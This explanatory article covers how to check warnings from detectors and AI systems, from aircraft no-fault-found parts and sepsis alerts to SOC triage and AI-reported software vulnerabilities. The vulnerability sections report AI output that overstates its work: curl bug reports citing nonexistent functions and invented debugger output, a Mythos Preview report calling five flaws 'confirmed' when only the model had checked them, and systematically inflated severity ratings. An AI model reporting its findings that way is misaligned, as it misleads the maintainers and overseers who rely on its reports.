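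When a part tests clean, the workshop returns it to the stores, and the next aircraft it is fitted to may have the same fault. Engineers call a part that keeps coming back a "rogue unit". One RAF workshop kept a database of how often each unit had come in and how many hours it had flown between visits, so staff could find and quarantine rogue units. A unit that fails on several aircraft is probably faulty even if it has passed every test, because the aircraft do not share a sensor or a cable.

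The official count of clean tests is probably too low. Some RAF staff avoided recording "no fault found" (NFF) because it felt like admitting defeat, and wrote phrases such as "tested satis" instead. Khan and colleagues mention that some UK aerospace engineers would prefer "fault not found", because "no fault found" suggests there was nothing to find. A construction vehicle maker told researchers that it had tried another name, but this only confused people.

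### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a warning about a gearbox has a 60% chance of being true. The inspection finds 70% of real faults (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of healthy gearboxes (its specificity), so it reports a fault in the other 5% of healthy gearboxes.

Out of 100 such warnings, 60 are true. The inspection finds 42 of these faults and misses 18. It also clears 38 of the 40 healthy gearboxes and wrongly reports a fault in two. That makes 56 clean results, of which 18 are wrong, so the chance that a gearbox with a clean result is faulty is

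18 / (18 + 38) = 32%

A clean inspection roughly halves the chance of a fault, but nearly one in three of the cleared gearboxes will still fail unless someone acts. Positive results are right 42 times out of 44, or 95% of the time. A technician who has seen how dependable they are may wrongly assume that clean results are just as dependable.

The same inspection leaves very different risks after different warnings.

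| Chance that the warning is true | Chance of a fault after a clean result | Chance of a fault if the inspection finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 61% |
| 30% | 12% | 86% |
| 60% | 32% | 95% |
| 80% | 56% | 98% |
| 90% | 74% | 99% |

If a warning has a 90% chance of being true, a clean result from this inspection is more likely to be wrong than right. For a single clean result to lower the chance of a fault from 60% to below 5%, an inspection with the same specificity would have to find about 97% of faults.

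The sensitivity has to be the figure for the specific fault predicted. A borescope might find 90% of burnt turbine blades and almost no cracks beneath the surface, so a technician could learn little about either from an average over all faults. The figure should also come from early-stage faults, since an inspection that reliably finds a broken gear may miss the small crack that set off a prediction.

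### After a clean inspection

The operator can inspect again with another method, replace the part anyway, or return the machine to service and watch it closely.

A second inspection helps only if it can find what the first one missed. If the 18 missed faults are all cracks on the far side of a gear, where the borescope can't see them, the chance of a fault will stay at about 32% however many times the technician repeats the borescope inspection. If an ultrasound inspection has the same error rates but its errors are independent of the borescope's, a clean ultrasound result lowers the chance to 13%.

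That may still be too high. In the running example, a missed fault costs ten times as much as a needless repair, so the operator should act whenever the chance of a fault is above 9% and no further check is possible. A second inspection that lowers the chance to 13% at best would not change the decision, so replacing the part straight away is cheaper. A second method that found 95% of faults would be worth using, because a clean result would lower the chance to about 2%.

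Replacing a part can also test whether it was faulty. If the warning stops once the new part is in, the old one probably was. The Korean researchers used this rule to label their alarms. A warning that stops isn't proof, though, because an intermittent fault may stop by itself, and new connectors may fix a problem that was never in the part. If the replacement is expensive, such as a whole engine, it may be better to leave the old part in place.

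Closer monitoring is worthwhile only if it can detect the suspected fault early enough to act. A helicopter registered as G-REDL crashed in the North Sea on 1 April 2009 after a week in which such monitoring had shown nothing. The original warning came from a chip detector (a magnetic plug that catches metal particles in the gearbox oil), not from AI.

After one warning, engineers inspected all the main gearbox's chip detectors and found no particles, according to AeroSafety World (2012). One detector seemed loose, so they replaced its body. After another warning, a technician found a small metal particle but thought it probably came from work on the rotor head earlier that month.

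UK accident investigators found that the particle came from a gear that was beginning to fail (AAIB, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL*, 2011). Engineers misidentified the metal as silver or cadmium plating. They asked the manufacturer for help by phone and email, but the manufacturer thought that the particles had come from a different detector and that the engineers had already done the relevant checks. As a result, nobody removed the gear module and examined the magnets inside it. The operator had begun planning to replace the gearbox, according to IMechE's *Crash helicopter's gearbox 'failed' with tragic consequences*, but the helicopter kept flying with the old one.

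AAIB's *Initial Report 2 G-REDL* (2009) notes that staff were already doing extra checks of the chip detector and found no sign of a coming failure. The vibration data showed nothing unusual either, but the monitoring system was poor at detecting damage to the bearings of that type of gear, so normal vibration was little evidence that the gear was sound. A ring of magnets inside the gearbox also made metal from the gear less likely to reach the main detector or the oil filter. About 36 flying hours after the technician found the particle, the gear broke apart and the rotor separated from the helicopter, killing all 16 people on board.

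Staff had also mistaken a screen with no alerts for a clean result. The day before the technician found the particle, the helicopter's monitoring system had recorded 667 chip warnings. Nobody investigated them because the ground computer showed no alert. That computer does not display alerts if the helicopter's data card has not been closed down correctly. On the last flight, the system recorded another chip about three minutes before the gearbox lost oil pressure, but the cockpit had no warning light for it.

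The AAIB recommended inspections inside the gear module, a cockpit warning for metal particles and further ways to detect damage, such as oil analysis. An operator who decides to monitor a machine should first work out how the suspected fault would change each reading, and how long before failure the change would appear. More frequent readings will not help if the fault would not change them.

### Faults caused by the inspection

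An inspection can damage a healthy machine. Technicians may leave a tool inside, pinch a seal or fail to tighten a bolt. *Aircraft maintenance*, from the Swiss aviation office (BAZL), reports that the maintenance problems it was notified of in 2024 mainly involved parts installed wrongly or incompletely. The office classed about 2% of the cases as more severe. These reports cover all kinds of maintenance and do not show how often inspections cause faults. An operator would need to know that rate before deciding whether to dismantle a machine.

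The risk of introducing a fault during an inspection matters more when the PPV is low. If dismantling a gearbox introduces a new fault once in 200 times, 200 dismantlings will cause about one. They can reveal up to 120 existing faults if 60% of the warnings are true, but at most four if 2% are true. For warnings that are even less likely to be true, dismantling could do more harm than good, especially if the new fault is more dangerous than the old one.

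Maintenance also makes later warnings harder to interpret. New parts can change a machine's normal readings, and Lin and colleagues left out the 50 flights after each fault partly because repairs can disturb the data. A warning soon after an inspection may therefore reflect a harmless change, an old fault the technicians missed or a new one they caused. On G-REDL, recent work on the rotor head was a possible harmless explanation for the metal particle. Technicians can reduce the confusion by recording what they touched and taking new readings before the machine returns to work.

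## Checking intrusion alerts and software flaws reported by AI

Analysts can usually check a security warning from a desk, without taking anything apart, because most of the evidence is in logs. The analysts who monitor an organisation's networks work in a security operations centre (SOC). They call warnings "alerts" and sorting them "triage". First-line analysts close the alerts that look harmless and escalate the rest to more senior colleagues.

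*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of about 14 months during which two of the researchers worked as first-line analysts in a large university's SOC. Most of their colleagues were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to another and waiting, and only a small part of it deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion.

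### One alert, step by step

Suppose a detector warns that a computer on a university network has contacted a suspicious internet address. The analyst first checks the raw log entry behind the alert, which gives the time, the two addresses and perhaps the amount of data sent. The entry can show that the detector misread the event, but not whether the contact was malicious.

To check an alert, the analyst needs a second source. Threat intelligence services keep lists of addresses that attackers have used. If the detector raised the alert because the address was on such a list, finding it there again adds no evidence. The computer's records are more useful, since they can show which program opened the connection and what it did next.

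Finding out whose computer it is takes three searches. At the university, a central log database shows which internal address made the connection. The network assigns these addresses to different devices at different times, so the analyst uses a second tool to find which device had the address at that moment and a third to find who owns the device. If the analyst gets the time wrong in the second search, the third may lead to the wrong person.

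The owner may be able to explain the connection. A phone call is safer than an email, because an intruder who controls the owner's account can also reply to email sent there.

Many alerts have a known harmless cause, such as a routine update service. Some analysts at the university looked up the outside address first. Others identified the computer first and skipped the outside searches once they found a harmless explanation. Stopping early saves time, but the explanation has to account for everything in the alert. For example, an update service explains a large download at night, but not a large upload to an unknown address.

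None of these steps has to be conclusive. Suppose 2% of such alerts are true, as in the worse of Axelsson's two cases, and that a routine updater made the connection in 60% of false alarms but only 5% of real intrusions. If the analyst finds the updater, the chance of an intrusion falls to about 0.2%. If not, it rises to about 5%, and the analyst can then ask the owner about the activity. Suppose owners fail to recognise the activity in 90% of real intrusions and 10% of false alarms. The chance then falls to about 0.5% if the owner recognises it and rises to about 30% if not.

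At the costs in the running example, a warning is worth checking further when its chance of being true is between 1% and 60%. The analyst should therefore close the alert if that chance is 0.2% or 0.5%, and escalate it if the chance is 30%, even though the alert is then probably false.

Escalation fails if the next person has stopped believing the alerts. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) gives the 2013 breach at the retailer Target as an example. A new $1.6 million malware detector raised an alarm. Analysts in Bangalore escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that staff commonly do this because, after seeing many false alarms, they don't trust a detector to act without disrupting the business.

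### What analysts mean by a false positive

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven security operations centers. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 18 agreed that a person had to take part in the first analysis of a possible attack.

In the interviews, practitioners used "false positive" both for false alarms and for benign triggers like those at the Illinois centre, where the detector is right but the activity is legitimate. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. Most of what they called false positives were benign triggers.

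A more accurate detector would still raise the Java alert, because the old version is present. Someone has to add the exception to the detector's settings or remember it. The organisation accepted a risk when it granted the exception, and an attacker can still use the old version. An analyst who closes the alert should therefore check that nobody has exploited the weakness since then.

Analysts began their checks with the tools they considered reliable. This is sensible if such a tool finds evidence of an attack. If it finds nothing, that may mean much less, because a tool that raises few false alarms can seem reliable even if it misses many attacks.

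### AI assistants in triage

Since 2022, many analysts have started using language models. In a study summarised by Banstola and colleagues, Singh and colleagues analysed 3,090 queries from 45 SOC analysts over ten months. The analysts mostly asked for help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made decisions themselves.

Banstola and colleagues built an assistant that performs the searches. It reads the alert, checks the outside address, finds the internal computer and its owner, and drafts a report. It can read the SOC's data but cannot change anything, so the only harm from a mistaken run is a wasted investigation. The model runs on the university's hardware, which keeps the names of students and staff off outside companies' servers.

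The assistant also takes a screenshot of the web page behind each search, so an analyst can check the original result instead of relying on the model's copy. Banstola and colleagues concluded that analysts adopted the assistant mainly because they could easily verify its output, and that accurate results alone would not have been enough.

Experienced analysts used the assistant on real alerts for the last four months of the study. In more than 90% of cases, they reused its output in their closing reports. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time per ticket. These estimates compare recorded times with the analysts' recollection of how long manual work took. The analysts who used the assistant most were also probably those it suited best.

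A high rate of reuse does not show that the reports were right. The researchers observed ordinary work and could not run a controlled experiment, so automation bias could explain part of the reuse. Analysts who had adjusted the assistant's instructions to their own habits trusted it more, but a report in a familiar layout can still miss an intrusion.

Over-reliance on language models was a central concern for the 25 people in a range of SOC jobs interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). Banstola and colleagues also cite an experiment by Kramer and others with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts and AI worked together, the summaries took less effort and were easier to read.

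Results were more impressive in a simulation reported in *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025), where an AI assistant cut false positives from 70% to 35% and investigation time from three hours to one. A filter can reduce false positives partly by discarding true alerts, so an organisation copying this approach should also count the true alerts the filter removes. Simulated attacks are also less varied than real ones.

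People make mistakes in triage too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace and asked which ones indicated a security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly. They may have been relying on experience that is hard to put into words, but a senior colleague cannot check a decision if no reasons are given, and an AI trained on such decisions may learn the employees' mistakes as well as their skill.

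### What a reproducer can settle

AI systems also read source code and warn of flaws in it. A maintainer, who looks after a program, can check some of these warnings much more conclusively than an analyst can check an alert. If the report includes a reproducer, a program or input that triggers the flaw, the maintainer can run it on an unmodified copy of the software and see whether the crash or other fault occurs. It is safest to do this on an isolated machine, because a reproducer is code from a stranger.

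If the fault appears when the maintainer runs the reproducer, the report is right about the behaviour, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The maintainer learns less if the fault does not appear, because the flaw may need another operating system, an unusual setting or two events at exactly the same moment. How much a failed reproducer proves depends on how often it would fail even when the flaw is real.

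Three questions remain after a successful run. One is whether an attacker can reach the flaw. Suppose a function crashes when it receives a 10,000-character file name. If the program always shortens names to 255 characters before calling the function, no outsider can cause the crash, even though a reproducer that calls the function directly would still cause it.

The maintainer also has to decide whether the flaw is an ordinary bug or a vulnerability, which lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A faulty line of code is an ordinary bug if it only lets users crash a program on their own laptop by typing an absurd command, but the same line is a vulnerability if it lets a stranger crash a company's web server over the internet.

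The last check is a vulnerability's severity, which depends on how people use the software. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. An AI rated the flaw critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 (low) because an attacker would first need a privileged internal credential. The code alone does not show how hard that credential is to get.

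### curl and the fake reports

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and phones, cars and games consoles all contain it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that there are up to 30 billion copies. From April 2019, the project paid for reports of security flaws through a bug bounty, with $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

Language models made it almost effortless to write a report that looked professional. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of an attack on curl's support for HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included instructions for reproducing the flaw and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it crashes. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the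 report.

About one report in six used to describe a real security flaw. Stenberg estimated that this fell to one in 20 or 30, so the team had to read three to five times as many reports to find each flaw.

Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. Banning them failed because they could open new accounts. The project then stopped paying bounties on 31 January, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. At the same time it moved from HackerOne, the website that had handled its reports, to the code-hosting site GitHub. It soon decided this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without a bounty, as *curl security moves again* (2026) explains.

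According to Stenberg, the fake reports had practically disappeared by spring. The end of the payments may have helped, but in early February he had written that the first data showed little effect. Better AI models probably explain more of the decline, because people kept using AI. Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that every one of the hundreds of reports curl received in the months before October 2026 involved AI to some extent.

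In May 2026, curl received a report from Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only the model itself had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour already covered in curl's documentation.

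By autumn, the reports were typically accurate and many had good reproducers, which made some of the work harder. A maintainer can dismiss a fake report on finding that a function it cites doesn't exist, but with an accurate report, the maintainer must carefully decide whether the flaw is reachable and whether it affects security. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) put the work at hours to days per report, with the better reports taking longer.

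The slides also quote the security company Contrast Security on a scan that cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. Contrast Security sells tools that find flaws in other ways, so it has a reason to stress this cost. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

### Forty-five findings in one morning

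In late October 2026, curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software for flaws. On 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's analysis rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The findings came with reproducers, and many also had a suggested fix. Two weeks later, *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) gave the curl team's first verdicts.

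| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The repair proposed for the finding in the last row would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability it was meant to fix. A team that installed the AI's repairs without checking them would have made curl less secure.

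The same 45 warnings have a PPV of 91% if ordinary bugs count as true warnings and 11% if only vulnerabilities do. A project might welcome such a scan to improve its code, but if it wanted only to protect its users from attack, it would find eight useless warnings for each useful one. Stenberg judged that the reports were of high quality but labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

The figure is low partly because curl had been raising its requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so the project might have accepted more of the findings a year earlier. About 43% of other reports during 2026 were ordinary bugs, roughly half the share in this batch. Several of the findings also concerned problems that no user had run into.

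Maintainers have a stake in the verdict too, because a confirmed vulnerability means extra work and some embarrassment. The curl project lets outsiders check its decisions. Under the procedure in Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), each suspected vulnerability appears on a public page with the label "ASSESS". The maintainers later change the label to "NONE", "LOW" or "MEDIUM", and anyone who disagrees can argue for another rating.

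Publishing a flaw before assessing it is safe only if the flaw is minor. Stenberg posted the 45 findings while they still had the "ASSESS" label, so attackers could have seen any serious flaw among them. This was fairly safe because the AI tended to overrate flaws, but it would be much riskier with an AI that often rated serious flaws as low severity.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's larger effort, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026. About 50 organisations used Mythos Preview on their own software, and Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

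Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. They tried to reproduce each flaw and rated its severity again. Of the 1,752, 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. Before writing to the maintainers, Anthropic or the firm also checked whether a fix already existed.

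Anthropic estimated from these rates that the scans had found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. The estimate assumes that the unchecked findings would hold up as often as the checked ones. The security company Echo warned, according to Help Net Security, that the checked findings were probably not a random sample and may have been the best candidates. If the 4,450 unchecked findings held up half as often, the total would be about 2,500.

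So far, the 90.6% applies only to the findings that someone chose to check. By Help Net Security's count, 21,119 of the 23,019 findings had not been reviewed by anyone outside Anthropic as of 22 May. Anthropic could test fairly cheaply whether the rate holds for the unchecked findings by having the firms assess a random sample of a few hundred.

The reason was a shortage of people. A high or critical flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Others preferred unchecked findings to a delay, so Anthropic sent 1,129 unchecked reports and the maintainers had to do all the checking.

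### The objections from VulnCheck

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of findings in September. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, including which ones customers should fix first, so the company gains if customers doubt free ratings from an AI developer. But readers can check his figures against the ledger.

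By then, Anthropic had 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 were in the ledger. Maintainers had fixed 202 of those, Anthropic had withdrawn 245, and two more were duplicates. Because the ledger had more withdrawals than fixes, Garrity questioned Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of assessed findings were real.

The withdrawals don't refute that claim. They make up 9% of the ledger, which is about what a 91.4% success rate would produce if every withdrawn finding was false. They also make up 55% of the 449 findings with a final outcome, but that share may be misleading because withdrawing a report can take much less time than repairing a flaw. Most of the findings in the ledger (2,096) were still waiting for maintainers, so the final withdrawal rate could be close to 9% or far higher.

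Garrity's objection about severity has more support. Of the findings with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Help Net Security compared ratings for 27 Glasswing vulnerabilities with entries in the CVE register, the standard public list of known flaws.

| Severity | Rating by Mythos Preview | Rating by maintainers and independent scorers |
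|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The AI rated 13 of the 27 too high and one too low. Some of this imbalance comes from how people chose which findings to check. The model had already rated all 1,752 findings in Anthropic's May figures high or critical, so reviewers who thought a finding was neither could only lower its rating. Severe flaws that the model had underrated would mostly be among the unchecked findings.

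Selection cannot explain the curl results, though. Almost all of those findings started with a low rating, so the maintainers had plenty of room to raise them, but they raised none and downgraded most to ordinary bugs. An operator should expect an AI's severity ratings to be too high and should not use them to decide which reports to check first.

The longer a finding waits for a check, the more likely someone else will discover the flaw, and that person may be an attacker. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them.

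Still, a batch of findings that is 90% real is exceptionally accurate by the standards of intrusion detection. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and considered the false positive rate better than that of human testers. It had the advantage of knowing what an attacker could reach, because it was checking its own code.

### A warning that outsiders cannot inspect

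Weaknesses in cryptography are often harder to check than flaws in a program. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. The other was on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic described both in detail.

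*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains how outsiders could check Anthropic's attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and the AES cipher. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can use it like a reproducer and see whether it recovers secret keys and forges signatures. The AES attack only reduces the work an attacker needs to do, and the remaining work may still be far too much to try. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but an expert still has to read the theorem and decide whether it describes the real cipher.

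On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are new algorithms that should resist quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption if anyone built one.

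The week before the announcement was confusing. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published an unrelated, theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography. On Wednesday, the NSA, the US agency for codebreaking and secure communications, issued a joint statement with two other agencies. It said that AI companies had found problems in some cryptography "currently in use", but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

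*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that the price of Bitcoin plunged. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes rumours that the finding had broken the encryption behind banking. Neither the companies nor the government has said whether the finding breaks any algorithm or only makes one somewhat weaker than people thought.

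Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a second opinion on Thursday 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, affected algorithms in use and was separate from Monday's paper. He would not name the algorithms, but said that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness.

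How much the NCSC's statement adds depends on whether the agency checked the discovery itself. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. British cryptographers can still test a mathematical argument themselves, no matter who sends it. If they did, they would probably have found any error by the AI companies or the NSA. If the NCSC relied on the American assessment, its statement adds little. Whitehouse's published remarks do not show which happened.

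The reassurance is weaker evidence than the confirmation. The US agencies reached their view of the threat "in consultation with these technology companies", so the companies that raised the warning also helped to judge its severity. Any claim about whether attackers will soon find the same weakness is also a forecast, which nobody can verify by checking the mathematics.

Outsiders can also look at what the companies are doing. Both now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Moving the date up is expensive, so they probably believe their own warning. But outsiders can't tell from this which algorithms are weak, and the companies could still be wrong about how urgent the problem is.

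If an attack broke an algorithm completely, the companies could prove it without publishing their method. Outsiders could create a key and challenge them to forge a signature for it. This test would reveal which algorithm was broken, and that might help attackers find the same weakness. The test would not work for a weakness that still leaves the attack too slow to carry out.

Most organisations don't need to confirm the warning before acting on it. They already had to replace their older cryptography because of quantum computers, so if the warning proves exaggerated, the main loss is the cost of doing the work early. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. The NCSC has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the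 highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional.

An organisation can begin by listing which algorithms it uses and where. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) also recommends being ready to change algorithms, which in practice means building systems so that staff can replace an algorithm without rewriting the software around it. Both steps help whichever algorithm turns out to be weak.

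## Checking clinical alerts

A software maintainer can often settle a warning by running a reproducer, but no single test settles whether a patient has sepsis. A nurse or doctor can start checking an alert within minutes by going to the patient, but then has to weigh several tests. Each test leaves some doubt, and the slowest takes days.

### What a sepsis alert predicts

Under Sepsis-3, a definition many researchers use, a patient has sepsis if the organs start to fail around the time of a suspected infection. Doctors grade the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys with the SOFA score, and a rise of two points counts as organ dysfunction. Medical records are not a reliable guide to who has an infection, so Wong and colleagues looked for patients who had received at least two doses of antibiotics and from whom staff had taken a culture (a sample in which a laboratory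 tries to grow bacteria).

An alert built on this definition predicts partly what will happen to the patient and partly what the staff will order. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the alert will count as false in the records.

The clinician at the bedside faces the simpler question of whether this patient has an infection that needs treatment now. These are the usual ways to find out.

| Check | Usual time | What it can reveal | Why it can mislead |
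|---|---|---|---|
| Examination and fresh vital signs | 5 to 10 minutes | Confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure, a likely site of infection | Pain, bleeding and dehydration can look similar |
| Lactate in the blood | Minutes to an hour | Poor circulation to the tissues | Seizures, liver disease and some drugs also raise it |
| Blood count | About an hour | Too many or too few white cells | Steroids and surgery change it too, and it can be normal in sepsis |
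| Urine test or chest X-ray | About an hour | Where an infection might be | Harmless bacteria in urine, or fluid in the lungs |
| Blood culture | One to several days | Bacteria in the blood | Many septic patients have none, and skin bacteria can get into the sample |

*Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* lists low sensitivity and long turnaround among the limitations of the last test, the culture, even though it seems the most conclusive. Suppose cultures grow bacteria in 40% of septic patients and 3% of others. A negative culture would then lower a patient's chance of sepsis only from 50% to 38%, and the result would arrive long after the doctor had to decide about treatment.

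Rereading the patient's chart is a poor check because the alert is based on the same chart. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the second version of the Epic model uses laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, diagnoses and medication. If someone typed a breathing rate of 61 instead of 16, the model would raise the score, and a doctor who read the chart would think the patient was in distress. A nurse who counted the patient's breaths for a minute would find the mistake.

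The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines divide cases much as the two thresholds in the cost model do. Under the guidelines, doctors should give antibiotics at once, ideally within an hour, if septic shock (sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure) is possible or sepsis is very likely. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, doctors should investigate quickly and give antibiotics within three hours if they are still concerned. If infection is unlikely, they should hold off on antibiotics and keep monitoring the patient.

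### The first Epic model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). According to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the model raised alerts on 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of those with sepsis. About one in eight alerts was for a patient who had sepsis.

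These results differ from Epic's own partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Timing was a worse problem. The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so the score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, but only 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If these figures use the usual scale for such models, on which guessing gives 50%, the last is barely better than guessing. An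 alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered the culture can be correct and still add no information. It also doesn't independently support the doctor's suspicion, because the score is partly based on what the doctor did in response to that suspicion.

### Do prompt confirmations save lives?

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed a rival, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). A clinician who receives its alert opens it, examines the patient's data and records whether sepsis seems likely. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria for inflammation and organ dysfunction, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*.

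In 2022, two linked papers reported how TREWS performed at five hospitals. Henry and colleagues found that it flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those. The 38% is only a rough substitute for the positive predictive value, because clinicians can confirm an alert wrongly. Adams and colleagues looked at deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises their finding that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That is 18.7% lower in relative terms.

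This does not show that prompt confirmation saved anyone, because staff did not choose at random which alerts to confirm promptly. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 septic patients are straightforward cases, of whom 10% die, and 400 are complicated cases, of whom 25% die. Staff promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for the first group and 40% of those for the second. Suppose also that prompt confirmation has no effect on mortality. The patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed would then number 640, with 88 deaths, a mortality of 14%. The other 360 patients would have 72 deaths, a mortality of 20%.

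Adams and colleagues could correct for differences in the records, such as age and organ function, but not for how ill a patient looked or how stretched the ward was. A well-staffed ward might confirm alerts sooner and also do everything else better. The bias could also run the other way, since doctors may respond fastest to the patients closest to death, which would hide part of a real benefit. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* treats TREWS as evidence that designing an alert together with clinicians improves survival, but the design of the Adams study cannot support that conclusion.

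A newer study has the same weakness in a more obvious form. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 ward patients whose data triggered an alert. The researchers compared the 1,409 patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. About 1.1% of the first group had a cardiac arrest, compared with 2.1% of the second, which works out to 15 and 31 arrests.

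But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would have been counted in the second group. If that happened to eight of the 31, half of the difference in arrests would come from how the researchers sorted patients. A randomised trial avoids this problem. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for one. Its clusters will switch to the AI system one at a time in random order, so the staff's response will not determine which group a patient is in.

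### Sepsis alerting in 2025 and 2026

Epic's second version, released in 2022, lacks some of the first version's faults, and each hospital can train it further on its own past patients. All four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues did this, so their results may not hold for a hospital that doesn't.

The researchers ran both versions on the same patients. At thresholds that caught 60% of septic patients, the old version had a PPV of 7% to 14%, and the new one had a PPV of 13% to 26%. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

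The new version also warns staff earlier. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. That should leave time for every check in the table except the blood culture. However, some of those orders may have been responses to the alert, in which case the clinicians might have suspected sepsis just as early without it.

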